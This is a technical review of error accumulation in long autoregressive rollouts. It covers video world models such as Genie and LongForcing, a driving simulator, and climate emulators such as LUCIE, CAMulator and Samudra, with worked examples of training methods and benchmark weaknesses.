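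Such a test would need to separate how long a place has been out of view from how long the world has been running. An agent could look at a house, turn away for 20 seconds and look back, first early in a session and then, with a newly encountered house, after two minutes. If the later return is much worse, accumulated errors are the likely cause. If both returns are good but the match becomes much worse once a house has been out of view for more than a minute, the limit is memory. Accumulated errors could spoil Genie's return visits even if its memory is good, as they seem to have done for Matrix-Game 3.5 in *SceneMemBench*. Project Genie's original 60-second cap prevented users from running the longer versions of this test.

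The score also needs a baseline, since views of two unrelated forests can look alike just because both are mostly leaves. Testers should therefore compare the view after the camera returns with views from other worlds generated from the same prompt. Earlier benchmarks also suggest including objects that change and checking that the camera moved away.

Some Genie worlds can be compared with a partial original. Users can now start a Genie 3 world from a 360-degree panorama, which shows everything visible from the starting point. A tester could explore for two minutes, return to that point and compare each direction with the panorama. heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports that Google also announced an extension of Project Genie to real locations from Street View, its collection of street photographs. A tester could then walk round a corner in the simulation and check whether the next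 building exists in the real place. DeepMind acknowledges that Genie 4 can't yet reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, but it gives no error rate.

Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that the model's responses are accurate. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* argues that a model can show a convincing ball rolling downhill without having learned the physics, and that it would be premature to rely on Genie 4 to predict the consequences of real decisions. The article attributes the problem partly to the model's short memory, but a longer memory would only help the model stay consistent with what it has already generated. According to heise online, Genie's researchers are thinking mainly of robotics and disaster simulation. Genie could, for example, simulate a dam release above a real town and show the same flooded streets on every return visit,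 with the water two metres too high each time.

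## Video generators trained to survive their own output

DeepMind has said little about how it trained Genie to last for minutes, but several groups working with smaller models have published detailed methods. Most convert a generator that produces about five seconds of video at once into one that continues a video piece by piece. GameNGen added noise to real past frames during training. Most of the newer methods instead have the model generate its own past frames, so it learns to continue from frames that contain its own mistakes.

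### A different noise level for every frame

An ordinary video diffusion model learns from clips in which every frame has the same amount of noise. Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Forcing*, gave each frame its own amount. One round of training works as follows:

1. Take a real clip and draw a noise level for each frame independently, from none at all to so much that nothing of the frame survives.
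2. Add the noise.
3. Go through the frames in order. At each one, the network combines the noisy frame with its memory of the earlier noisy frames and estimates the added noise.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error of these estimates, summed over the clip.

Noise acts here as a partial mask, leaving a frame fully visible when there is none and hiding it when the frame is pure noise. Giving frames random noise levels produces every mixture of visible and hidden frames, including the one a rollout needs, with a clean past and a hidden next frame. When the model generates video, the user can choose how quickly each frame loses its noise. Near frames can become sharp while later ones are still noisy, which suits prediction because a little uncertainty about the next frame leads to much more about later ones. Chen and colleagues report stable rollouts well past the length of the training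 clips, where the comparison models diverged.

The model still never trains on its own mistakes, and random noise doesn't closely resemble them. *LongForcing* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's AMAP group and Tsinghua University, measured 20 generated videos as they drifted and found that their latent codes tended to shift in the same direction across videos. A network can learn to remove random speckle without learning to correct a slow, consistent shift in colour.

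### Practising on generated frames

*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the real past frames from this stage of training. The model generates a first chunk of video from random noise, stores it, generates the second chunk from the first, and continues until the clip is complete. The training algorithm then scores the whole clip.

*Self Forcing* scores the model's clips by whether, taken together, they resemble real ones. It can't compare each clip with a recording, because no recording shows what should have followed frames that the model made up. Lamb and colleagues had a similar aim for the activations of recurrent networks in *Professor Forcing*, which Huang and colleagues cite as an inspiration.

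They tried three ways of scoring clips, one of which, distribution matching distillation (DMD), recurs in the later methods. DMD adds noise to the finished clip and passes it to two diffusion networks. The first is a frozen teacher that has learned from real video. The second keeps learning from clips made by the student, the model being trained. Each network estimates the score, which here means the direction of change that would make the clip more probable. The difference between the two estimates shows how to make the student's clips more like the teacher's.

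Suppose brightness is all that matters. Real clips have an average brightness of 0.5 and the student's clips 0.6, with the same bell-shaped spread σ. For a bell curve with mean μ, the score at brightness x is (μ − x)/σ². The difference is

(0.5 − x)/σ² − (0.6 − x)/σ² = −0.1/σ²,

so every clip gets the same push towards darker, however bright it is already. If the picture brightens only near the end of the clip, the networks can detect that too, because they look at all the frames together.

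An earlier method, CausVid, also used DMD, but it scored clips that the student had generated from noisy *real* frames. Huang and colleagues point out that CausVid was therefore correcting a kind of video the student doesn't produce when it is actually used.

Backpropagating through every denoising step of every frame would take too much memory, so Huang and colleagues use a student model that denoises in only a few steps, backpropagate through only the last step of each chunk, and treat earlier chunks as fixed. The student learns to continue from flawed frames but gets no direct training signal to make early frames easier to continue from. The trained model generates 17 frames per second on a single H100 GPU.

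### Short pieces of long videos

A teacher that handles only a few seconds of video can't score a whole minute, so *Self-Forcing++* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the student generate a long video and the teacher score a short segment taken from somewhere in it. The teacher can then detect, for example, that the five seconds after the 50-second mark are too bright, even though it can't generate a full minute itself.

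Cui and colleagues report that videos stayed coherent at up to 20 times the length the teacher can produce. With more computation, the videos reached 4 minutes 15 seconds. This is reported as over 50 times the length of the baseline model's videos, which implies that those last about five seconds. The 4-minute-15-second length is 99.9% of the longest video for which the base model can number its frames, so the architecture may have limited the length before visible decay did.

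### Failures that begin after training stops

*LongForcing* gives a precise account of what short training misses. Let g_t be a drift detector, any rule that gives the video up to step t a score between 0 and 1, and choose a threshold γ. The first drift time is the first step at which the detector exceeds the threshold:

τ = min{t ≥ 1 : g_t > γ}.

A step here is one chunk of 12 frames, or 0.75 seconds. For a shorter length H₁ and a longer length H₂,

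P(τ ≤ H₂) − P(τ ≤ H₁) = P(H₁ < τ ≤ H₂).

Suppose 5% of a model's videos start to drift within 5 seconds and 60% within 20 seconds. Training on 5-second rollouts can penalise the drift in that 5% of videos, but not in the 55% that start to drift between 5 and 20 seconds, because the rollouts end before that drift begins.

If a failure has probability h of appearing within the training length, the probability that none of N clips of that length contains it is (1 − h)^N. When the failure never appears within that length, h is 0 and this probability is 1 for every N, so generating more short clips doesn't help.

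Self-Forcing++ avoids this problem because its student generates long videos. But its teacher evaluates only short segments, and *LongForcing* proves that a model can get every short segment right and still get the whole video wrong. The proof uses sequences of zeros and ones, which can be read as three frames of a lamp that is on (1) or off (0). One model generates only 000, 011, 101 and 110, with equal probability, and another generates only 001, 010, 100 and 111, also with equal probability. Under both models, any two neighbouring frames are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. A teacher that evaluates two frames at a time therefore can't distinguish the models, although they never generate the same video. Similarly, a long video could show a red door, then a street, then the same door in blue, even if every five-second piece looked perfect.

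If the teacher scores the whole rollout, the student's probability of drifting can be bounded. Let ℓ be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the student's videos to the teacher's, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. The student's probability of drifting within the scored length then exceeds the teacher's by at most √(ℓ/2). For example, if ℓ = 0.02 and the teacher drifts 5% of the time, the student drifts at most 15% of the time. The bound doesn't cover frames beyond the scored length, and it is weak if the teacher itself drifts often.

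Beyond that length, everything depends on whether the model can recover. Suppose someone checks the video at regular intervals. A good picture becomes a degraded one by the next check with probability at most A, and a degraded picture becomes good again with probability at least η. If these limits hold indefinitely, along with a technical condition that makes the process settle, the long-run share of degraded checks is at most

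A/(A + η).

With A = 0.02 and η = 0.18, the picture is degraded in at most 10% of checks. Lowering η to 0.02 raises the limit to 50%. *LongForcing* presents these limits as assumptions and doesn't measure whether its models meet them.

### Trained for 20 seconds, run for 24 hours

LongForcing fine-tunes the teacher on longer clips of 321 frames, or about 20 seconds. The student generates 321 frames from its own output, and the teacher scores them all at once. Training takes a lot of compute because relating every frame to every other requires computation that grows with the square of the clip's length, but the finished student runs as fast as before.

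*LongForcing* compares four training lengths. The action score measures how well a 60-second rollout follows keyboard movement commands, and aesthetic drift measures how much visual appeal the rollout loses. The last column is an overall quality score for 30-second videos generated from text.

| Training rollout | Action score | Aesthetic drift (lower is better) | Text-to-video score |
|---|---|---|---|
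| 5 seconds | 64.4 | 56.6 | 81.9 |
| 10 seconds | 56.2 | 60.2 | 78.0 |
| 15 seconds | 83.4 | 43.3 | 79.2 |
| 20 seconds | 88.3 | 42.4 | 82.8 |

A training length of twenty seconds gives the best result in every column, but ten seconds is worse than five in all of them. Longer training gives the teacher more failures to correct, but the teacher may not correct them well. Each text-to-video model had a separately trained teacher, so some of the unevenness may come from the teachers.

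People also preferred the longer training. In a blind comparison on 20 cases, twenty evaluators chose the 20-second version in 72% of judgments and the 5-second version in 16%, and called the rest ties.

A larger LongForcing model scored 76.8 for following commands on WorldRoamBench, a test with 60-second rollouts, against 69.7 for Genie 3 and 36.1 for LingBot-World v2, the best open rival. These scores are multiplied by a control rate, roughly the share of test runs in which the model responds to the controls at all. Dividing it out gives a different picture:

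| Model | Control rate | Action score, unweighted | Aesthetic drift, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 79.8% | 87.4 | 14.9 |
| LongForcing | 87.9% | 87.4 | 22.5 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 40.4% | 89.3 | 22.6 |

LongForcing leads LingBot-World v2 only because it responds more often, which matters a great deal to a player. The two drift equally, and Genie 3 drifts less than either.

The longest LongForcing rollout ran for 24 hours, which at 16 frames per second is about 1.4 million frames, or 115,000 steps. Others ran for 10 and 54 minutes. The evidence for all of them is a series of snapshots in which scenes and characters remain recognisable. The snapshots show that the picture hasn't degraded into noise or saturated colour, which is remarkable after 115,000 steps, but not what happened between them or whether the player's actions at hour 2 still affected the world at hour 20.

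### A driving model that learns to recover

Many long-video methods keep the opening frames in the context permanently, as an anchor for colours and faces. *HorizonDrive*, from a group that includes the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, argues that this works badly for driving, where the car soon leaves its opening scene behind. Its developers trained the model to recover instead:

1. Start an ordinary driving model from real frames, and let it run on its own output while it follows the controls from a recorded drive.
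2. Take 11 successive frames from this damaged rollout as the history.
3. Train the model to continue from them with the frames that came next in the *real* recording.

Training starts with badly damaged histories from late in the rollout and moves towards lightly damaged ones. Later, it also blends generated frames into real ones around the join, so the model doesn't always have to jump from a wrong scene to the right one. Unlike Self Forcing, which scores the whole clip, this method has a correct output to train towards, because the model follows the same controls as the recorded car.

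The recovered model then becomes the teacher for a faster student. The teacher handles only 40 new frames at a time, but because it can continue from its own flawed output, it can roll forward and supervise the student for much longer. The student's FVD (lower is better) was 141.9 when neither network had recovery training, 128.8 when only the student had it, 107.5 when only the teacher had it, and 93.0 when both did. The student apparently inherits drift from its teacher.

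The flat FID curve covers 19 chunks of 10 frames, or 19 seconds at the 10 frames per second that *HorizonDrive* reports for its own recordings. The test clips come from nuScenes, a public driving dataset whose recordings last about 20 seconds, so the curve could hardly run much longer. The FID of Self-Forcing++ rose steadily over the same period, even though it was retrained with the same base model, data and controls. Its FID averaged 28.8 over full rollouts, compared with 13.8 for HorizonDrive. The appendix describes the curve as FID on each "cumulative" chunk. If each point pools all the chunks so far, the good early frames partly hide any later decline.

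### Where the other cars go

Shuffling the 19th chunks among the simulated drives would leave the FID for that chunk unchanged, so a flat FID curve can't show whether a particular van turned left.

For every future frame, HorizonDrive receives a road map, boxes marking the other vehicles, and the movement of its own car, and it generates a street scene to match. It doesn't predict where the van goes. Much of what could drift in a freely running simulation comes from outside the model, as with the stored map in MultiGen, the DOOM model.

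The researchers report two measures of position. One is the average error in the direction the camera faces, which was 2.6° for HorizonDrive and 3.8° for Self-Forcing++. The other compares the shape of the camera's path with the real one, and HorizonDrive scored 3.27 against 3.61 for Self-Forcing++ (lower is better). This comparison allows stretching in time, so a car that arrives late can still score well. Since the model receives the path as an input, both measures test whether it follows instructions, and neither covers other road users.

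In another demonstration, a planning program steers the simulated car using the generated frames, so the car no longer follows the recording. How accurately the other cars respond matters here, because a driver behind might brake when the simulated car does. *HorizonDrive* includes images from these runs that show coherent roads and traffic, but it doesn't compare the other cars' behaviour with that of real drivers.

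### Drift without a mismatch

Training on generated frames may not fully cure drift, because the train-test mismatch does not appear to be the only cause. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites reports of colour shift and blurring even in models trained without the mismatch.

*HorizonDrive* offers evidence for another cause. The scoring stage can use classifier-free guidance, as Genie 2 does, to strengthen the effect of the driving controls on the teacher's target. FVD was 184.1 with guidance at all noise levels, 110.8 without guidance, and 93.0 when the researchers gradually confined guidance to low noise levels. They attribute the worst score to oversaturated colours. Slightly exaggerated colours in the target do little harm in one chunk, but in a rollout the next chunk starts from those colours and may exaggerate them again.

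### What a frozen picture would score

A video model that froze after five seconds and repeated its last good frame for the rest of the minute would score well on many of the measures in these papers.

*LongForcing* plots a drift score that compares each frame with the first five seconds of the same video. Half of the score reflects a fall in a learned measure of human preference, and the other half reflects an increase in saturated pixels, pixels at the limits of the colour range, and sharp colour edges. A video that never changed would get a perfect score of 0. A video that faded into grey fog could also get a perfect score on the second half, because fog has few saturated pixels and few edges, so only the preference measure would penalize it. 20-second training cut the drift score at 59 seconds from 67.5 to 31.9 for videos generated from text, and from 64.8 to 49.0 for interactive worlds.

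VBench-Long, a widely used set of tests for long video, has the same weakness in some of its parts. Subject consistency rewards a main subject that looks the same throughout, and a still image is as consistent as possible. Dynamic degree, which measures how much movement the videos contain, is there to catch this. The 30-second results in *LongForcing* show the two pulling against each other:

| Method | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Image quality |
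|---|---|---|---|
| LongLive | 38.9 | 98.4 | 68.4 |
| Self Forcing | 41.9 | 97.8 | 67.7 |
| LongForcing | 60.9 | 97.4 | 64.2 |
| Causal Forcing | 75.5 | 96.2 | 66.9 |

Among the four methods, those whose videos move less keep their subjects more consistent. LongLive's videos move least and also have the best image quality. Four methods are too few to establish a rule, and a video with little movement isn't necessarily bad, but a high consistency score is hard to interpret without the movement score. More movement isn't always better either. The LongForcing model trained on 15-second rollouts had a dynamic degree of 94.9, but its videos matched their text descriptions worse than those of the other three versions.

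Videos can also decay visibly despite high average scores. *Focused Forcing* (2026), which speeds up such models by choosing which past frames they use, reports that Self Forcing scores 96.6 for subject consistency and 98.3 for smooth motion. Yet in an example from the same paper, a dog and its background become increasingly unstable over the course of a Self Forcing video.

A still image is less likely to get a good FVD when the real footage moves, as driving footage does. In *HorizonDrive*'s comparison, HY-WorldPlay had the best motion score, 99.5 out of 100, and by far the worst FVD, 580.7. Part of that gap may arise because it received only the opening of each drive and no driving controls.

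### How far past training the tests go

The lengths below count training rollouts, the longest rollouts with published scores, and the longest that the researchers show only as pictures.

| Model | In training | Longest with scores | Longest shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongForcing, 20-second version | 20 s (27 steps) | 60 s (80 steps) | 24 hours (115,000 steps) |
| LongForcing, 5-second version | 5 s (7 steps) | 60 s (80 steps) | 60 s |
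| HorizonDrive | 20 s (20 steps) | 20 s (20 steps) | 1 minute (60 steps) |

HorizonDrive's flat curve covers only rollout lengths it practised in training, so it shows that the training worked but not that the stability lasts. The 20-second LongForcing model has scores at three times its training length, where some drift remains. The only test at a much larger multiple is of the 5-second version, at twelve times its training length, and that version decays badly. *LongForcing* gives no scores for the equivalent four-minute rollout of the 20-second version.

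Self-Forcing++ generated videos more than four minutes long. Comparing that length with the teacher's five seconds overstates how far the student went beyond its training, because it trained on its own long rollouts.

### What the teacher cannot supply

These methods reduce the drift towards saturated colours, blur and broken shapes, often by a lot. They are less effective at keeping details consistent once the frames showing them have left the model's context. Self Forcing keeps a fixed number of recent frames and drops the oldest as each new one arrives. HorizonDrive's model has a context of 11 frames, about a second. A teacher model that processes 20 seconds at once may detect that a red door has come back blue. But if the door has left the student's context, the student can at best learn to choose a common colour for doors. This situation seldom arises in HorizonDrive, since cars rarely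 turn back within 20 seconds and the map is supplied externally.

The whole-clip score doesn't measure trajectory accuracy. Any continuation that the teacher rates as realistic scores well, even if it isn't what would have happened.

In principle, matching the distribution of whole clips could give statistical accuracy, which would be more useful to the dam operator than a realistic picture. But DMD minimizes the KL divergence from student to teacher, which strongly penalizes the student for producing what the teacher never would, and only mildly for omitting what the teacher does produce. Suppose a teacher for a reservoir simulator produces a flood in 10% of simulated years, and the student reproduces the other 90% perfectly but never produces a flood. The divergence from student to teacher is only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. The divergence from teacher to student would be infinite, because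 the student gives no probability to something the teacher regularly produces.

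## Climate emulators that run for a century

Climate emulators run for simulated decades or centuries, while video models run for minutes or, at most, a day. The emulators are networks trained to reproduce a physics simulation or an observational record, usually of the atmosphere or ocean. A typical emulator takes the world's temperatures, winds and humidity, predicts their values six hours ahead, and uses that prediction as the next input.

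### Forecasting weather and reproducing climate

A weather forecast has to follow the atmosphere's actual trajectory. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is no better than a randomly chosen day from the same season. Meteorologists usually put this limit at around two weeks.

Better measurements can't extend the limit indefinitely. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies spread to larger ones, and that they spread faster the smaller the eddies are. In a standard description of turbulence, halving the size of an eddy cuts the time an error needs to spread from it to about 63%. Suppose the largest eddies take five days. Adding up all the smaller scales gives

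5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Measuring smaller and smaller eddies adds smaller and smaller terms to this sum. In the logistic map, by contrast, each tenfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurement adds about the same number of steps to the forecast.

Climate is the distribution of weather, such as the average January temperature, the spread around it, and the number of storms in a decade. Reproducing it takes statistical accuracy, which a rollout can keep after it no longer matches the actual weather. A score for trajectory accuracy can favour the worse climate model. Suppose the temperature in a town varies around its seasonal average with standard deviation σ. Beyond the predictability limit, a realistic rollout is independent of the real weather, so the mean squared difference between them is σ² + σ² = 2σ², and the typical error is 1.41σ. A model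 that always predicts the seasonal average has a typical error of only σ, but it never produces a heatwave. Tests of long runs therefore compare averages, variability and extremes.

### How small waves spoil a long run

Networks such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet rival physics-based models at forecasting the weather several days ahead. *LUCIE* (Guan, Arcomano and colleagues, 2024) says that such networks may become numerically unstable after two weeks, or develop an unrealistic climate if they run for years.

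Guan and colleagues attribute this mainly to small scales, following a 2023 analysis by Chattopadhyay and Hassanzadeh. A Fourier transform splits a weather map into waves of different lengths, and the map's spectrum gives the strength of each. Long waves are usually much stronger than short ones. Suppose a long wave has an amplitude of 10 degrees and a short one 0.1 degrees. Leaving out the short wave adds a squared error of only 0.01% of the long wave's variance, so ordinary training does little to correct the omission.

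A small error in the ripple at each step can compound over a long run. If the ripple should keep its strength but the network multiplies it by 1.01 every six hours, it is about 1.5 times too strong after a ten-day forecast of 40 steps and about two million times too strong after a year, or 1,460 steps. With a factor of 0.99, it has almost vanished after a year. Real waves interact, so they don't grow or shrink at a constant rate, but the interactions also pass errors from short waves to long ones. These effects help explain why some weather networks blow up while others become blurred.

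### LUCIE: a century from ten years of data

LUCIE is a deliberately small emulator. It covers the globe with grid points 3.75 degrees apart and predicts temperature, humidity, two components of wind, surface pressure and rainfall. Guan and colleagues trained it in 2.4 hours on one GPU, using ten years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. LUCIE has no ocean, and its only external inputs are the incoming sunlight and the height of the land.

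To limit the build-up of error, the network predicts how the state changes, and the program adds this change to the present state:

X(t + 6 hours) = X(t) + N(X(t)).

Here N is the network's output and X is everything except rainfall, which the network predicts from scratch at each step. Most of the state carries over automatically, so the network can't damage it by copying it badly. Guan and colleagues report that this made long runs much more stable.

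The second remedy is spectral regularisation, an extra penalty for getting the spectrum wrong. For the predicted changes, the training loss is

(1 − α) × squared error + α × difference between the predicted and true spectra,

where α sets the balance. The spectral term covers only the regions outside the tropics. It adds up absolute differences, not squares, so in the earlier example leaving out the ripple costs 1% as much as leaving out the long wave, instead of 0.01%.

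Guan and colleagues trained LUCIE on single steps but chose the final version by its behaviour in long runs. Late in training, they regularly ran the network for two simulated years, or about 2,920 steps, and kept the new version only if its average temperature in the second year had become more accurate. This can catch failures that develop too slowly to appear in a single step.

They then made 100 copies of LUCIE with slightly different network weights and ran each for 100 years. The table compares LUCIE's long-term averages with ERA5's averages for 2000–2010. SPEEDY is a simplified physics model that runs on the same grid.

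| Root-mean-square error of the average | LUCIE | LUCIE without spectral penalty | SPEEDY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| East–west wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.74 | 3.58 |
| Rainfall (mm per day) | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.49 |

SPEEDY is a modest baseline, but LUCIE's errors are small for a network trained on ten years of weather. The spectral penalty made LUCIE's climate more accurate, but it wasn't essential for stability at this coarse resolution, since the version without it also completed a 100-year run.

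LUCIE reproduces the daily and yearly temperature range well. But its temperatures vary too little from year to year in the tropical Pacific, where El Niño, a recurring warming of the ocean surface, causes large swings in the real climate. It also misses much of the variation near the edge of the sea ice. LUCIE can't produce either kind of variation because it doesn't simulate the ocean or sea ice.

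The 100 runs contain 10,000 simulated years, so an event that LUCIE produces once in 500 years should appear about 20 times. That is enough to estimate how often the event happens in LUCIE, but not necessarily in reality. More simulated years would reduce the sampling error without correcting any wrong frequencies the network has learned. When Guan and colleagues compared LUCIE with 40 years of ERA5, it produced extremes too often for most variables. Rainfall and surface pressure matched better, but the researchers warn that rainfall above 100 millimetres in six hours, the range that matters most to a dam operator, shouldn't be considered realistic.

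### CAMulator: balancing air, water and energy

A network can also create or destroy air, water or energy by mistake. If the mistake has the same sign at every step, even a tiny one can become a steady drift. Chapman, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *CAMulator*, deal with this directly. Their network emulates CAM6, the atmosphere of a leading American climate model, in six-hour steps. After every step, a program corrects the output in a fixed order:

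1. It replaces impossible negative values, such as negative rainfall, with zero.
2. It rescales surface pressure so that the total mass of dry air stays the same.
3. It rescales rainfall so that the water budget balances.
4. It rescales temperature so that the energy budget balances.

Suppose evaporation adds 100 units of water to the air and the amount of water in the air rises by 2. Rain and snow must have removed the other 98. If the network predicted only 95, the program multiplies precipitation everywhere by 98/95, or about 1.03. This balances the global total but doesn't correct errors in where the rain falls.

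Chapman and colleagues adapted these corrections partly from ACE2, an atmosphere emulator from the Allen Institute for AI. Its predecessor, ACE, was trained on 100 years of simulated climate and, according to Guan and colleagues, needs sea surface temperatures from an external source. CAMulator needs them too, along with incoming sunlight and fixed maps of land and terrain.

Without the corrections, CAMulator still ran stably, but it lost air, water and energy and settled into the wrong climate about halfway through the first month. A network can be stable around the wrong state, so a long run without a crash is weak evidence of accuracy.

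In twelve runs covering 1979–2014 with observed sea temperatures, the corrected version followed CAM6's warming trend. When the researchers used sea temperatures from 2000 throughout, it showed no trend, which suggests that the emulator doesn't create a false trend. They have seen no crashes with the final version, which they chose by running each candidate for ten years and comparing its average temperature and rainfall with CAM6's, much as LUCIE's developers did.

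These results depend heavily on the supplied sea temperatures, which contain much of the warming as well as El Niño, so CAMulator has to predict only how the atmosphere responds. It gets the pattern of El Niño rainfall mostly right, with a correlation of 0.935 with CAM6, but the response is slightly too weak. Two other large patterns of variation, over the North Pacific and the North Atlantic, are also somewhat weak. Greenland is too warm, probably because the emulator doesn't represent ice. The heaviest rain is too light in the deep tropics and too heavy at middle latitudes.

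### Samudra: an ocean on a ten-year loop

The ocean changes more slowly than the atmosphere, so an emulator can take longer steps. *Samudra* (Dheeshjith, Subel and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on about 40 years of output from OM4, a physics model of the ocean. The network predicts sea level, along with temperature, salinity and currents from the surface to the sea floor. A second version leaves out the currents. Each state is a five-day average, and the network takes two states and predicts the next two. During training, it runs on its own output for four passes, or 40 days.

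The emulator takes the wind's drag on the ocean surface and the heat flowing into or out of the ocean as inputs. For long runs, Dheeshjith and colleagues repeated the values for 1990–2000. They chose this decade because the ocean as a whole gained almost no heat, which minimizes temperature drift. The 400-year run repeats the same ten years 40 times, so it tests whether the emulator drifts by itself, not what the ocean would look like after 400 years of real weather.

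Both versions of the emulator stayed stable for the full 400 years. Over a century, the average ocean temperature was 3.215°C in the version with currents and 3.225°C in the version without, compared with 3.219°C in OM4. The faster version simulates a century in about 1.3 hours on one GPU, while OM4 needs about eight days on 4,671 processor cores.

Variability was less accurate. In an eight-year test, the global average temperature near the surface varied about 77% as much as in OM4 in the version with currents, and 64% as much in the version without. Over the century, however, temperatures in the version with currents varied too much, especially in the deep ocean, and its El Niños were strong but almost identical from one ten-year loop to the next. The version without currents varied more naturally between loops, but its El Niños were too weak in the eight-year test.

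Both versions also underestimated the slow temperature trends in the test years by 20% to 50% at most depths. When Dheeshjith and colleagues tried predicting the change in the state, as LUCIE does, the predicted warming trends became more accurate, but long runs became unstable. The method that helped LUCIE doesn't necessarily work for a slower system.

One possible reason is that errors in predicted changes add up. If each five-day change is 0.001°C too warm, the ocean gains 0.07°C in a year and 7°C in a century. A network that predicts the state directly can cancel such errors by pulling the temperature back towards values seen in training, but it may also cancel part of a real warming trend.

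### Thermalizer: cleaning the state during the run

In *Thermalizer*, Pedersen, Zanna and Bruna (2025) treat the errors in a long rollout as noise to be removed. They tested the method on two idealised turbulent flows, not on a climate model.

They begin with a formula for how the simulated and real histories separate. Let δ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the next state and the emulator's, averaged over the states that the *real* system visits. After the system has settled into its usual behaviour, the divergence between complete histories of T steps is about

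D(T) ≈ Tδ.

The formula measures how well the emulator accounts for real histories, so it averages δ over real states, where training reduces it. For histories that the emulator generates, the average is over the states it visits, where δ may be far larger because of the same train-test mismatch.

D(T) can grow steadily even when the simulated climate is correct. Two weather simulators could produce the same long-run share of rainy days, while one switches between wet and dry slightly more often. A longer record makes the two simulators easier to tell apart.

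To keep the emulator near states like those in its training data, Pedersen and colleagues trained a diffusion model on snapshots of the true flow. After each emulator step, part of this model estimates how much noise the current state contains. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program adds a matching amount of random noise and then removes noise in small stages. This should produce a more typical state that still resembles the one before it. GameNGen used noise during training for a similar purpose, but here a separate network corrects the state during the rollout. Like GameNGen, this method can't correct a state that looks normal but is wrong.

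Over the first few hundred steps, the emulated flows drifted from the true ones until they no longer matched. The error then stayed level for a while because the emulated flow was still realistic turbulence. Most uncorrected emulators then broke down within a few thousand steps. With the repairs, every run lasted the full 10,000 steps, and some test runs reached 100,000. In one setup, a 10,000-step run needed only about 140 denoising stages in total.

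The comparison may overstate the method's benefit. One of the emulators was originally trained on four-step rollouts and remained stable for 20,000 to 50,000 steps without the method. Pedersen and colleagues cut its training rollouts to two steps so that it would fail about as early as the others. They also had to tune the thresholds separately for each emulator. After 100,000 steps, one of the flows consistently had too little kinetic energy. The method also assumes that the system's statistics stay fixed over time, so applying it to a climate with seasons would need further work.

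### Sampling the next state instead of averaging it

If several next states are possible, a network that minimises squared error tends to predict their average, which is smoother than any of them. A generative emulator samples one possibility instead. Zhou, Wikner and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems*, compared several ways to do this. An ordinary diffusion model builds each new state from pure noise. A stochastic interpolant starts from the present state x₀ and turns it gradually into the next state x₁ along the path

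x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁ + (1 − τ)√τ z,

where z is random noise and τ runs from 0 to 1. The noise disappears at both ends. Since six hours change much of the atmosphere only a little, the network may have less to do than if it started from nothing.

Zhou and colleagues trained the emulators on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a climate model of intermediate complexity, and compared the averages of ten-year rollouts, about 14,600 steps, with PlaSim's own. They report that the stochastic interpolant had the lowest biases. The emulators received sunlight and fixed maps of the land as inputs, along with sea surface temperatures and sea ice that repeated every year, so the test leaves out El Niño and any lasting change in the ocean. Two ten-year runs of PlaSim itself would also differ slightly, so part of any small bias is due to chance.

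In the turbulence test, a single random forecast from the interpolant had an error of 0.44, on a scale where predicting the average everywhere gives an error of about 1. Averaging eight forecasts reduced the error to 0.33, because averaging removes details that the model can't predict. The average suits a user who wants the best single guess, but one who wants realistic floods and droughts needs the individual samples.

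In the same test, the generative models also lost fine detail because they worked on compressed states, not because of the rollout. Most had a spectral error of about 0.79 for the smallest structures, where 0 is perfect. Compressing and restoring the true flow, without predicting anything, gave the same error. A conventional network that worked on the uncompressed flow had an error of 0.41, though most of the generative models beat it on overall error.

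### Counting steps instead of years

Errors compound with every step, however much time the step covers. LUCIE's century-long run takes 146,100 six-hour steps (36,525 days). A model that generates one frame per step reaches the same number of steps after about 1 hour 41 minutes at 24 frames per second.

| Rollout | Length of a step | Time covered | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather forecast | 6 hours | 10 days | 40 |
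| GameNGen, latest clips that people rated | 0.05 seconds | 10 minutes | 12,000 |
| Stochastic interpolant, climate test | 6 hours | 10 years | 14,600 |
| Samudra, longest run | 10 days (two states) | 400 years | 14,600 |
| CAMulator, historical run | 6 hours | 36 years | 52,600 |
| Thermalizer, longest run | Not in calendar time | Not in calendar time | 100,000 |
| LongForcing, longest video | 0.75 seconds | 24 hours | 115,000 |
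| LUCIE | 6 hours | 100 years | 146,100 |

Samudra's four-century simulation takes about as many steps as ten minutes of video. The longest LongForcing video takes nearly as many steps as LUCIE's century-long simulation, although snapshots are the only evidence of the video's quality.

Longer steps give errors fewer chances to build up, but they make each prediction harder. Köhler tested this with simple patterns that move across a grid. Networks that use only nearby grid points failed when the pattern moved too far in one step, because the relevant information lay outside those points. In the atmosphere, a jet-stream wind of 50 metres per second covers 1,080 kilometres in six hours. That is about ten grid cells at a spacing of one degree near the equator, but fewer than three on LUCIE's coarse grid. Long steps can also discard important short events. A five-day average may suit the deep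 ocean, but it would hide the peak of a flood that lasts one afternoon.

The difficulty of a rollout depends on more than the number of steps. A video model has to remember objects that have left the picture, whereas a climate emulator receives a map of the whole globe at every step. The emulator also receives sunlight and, in some cases, sea temperatures from an outside source, so these inputs don't drift with its predictions. If CAMulator gets a storm wrong, the supplied sea temperatures still keep it close to the right season. Guan and colleagues found that adding sunlight as an input greatly improved LUCIE's stability over long runs.

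### Must an emulator eventually diverge?

Köhler argues in his doctoral thesis that errors compound at every step and that, in general, no amount of training can fully prevent divergence on a sufficiently hard problem. Chapman and colleagues, however, describe CAMulator as stable over "indefinite climate integrations", and Pedersen and colleagues claim that their method allows arbitrarily long rollouts.

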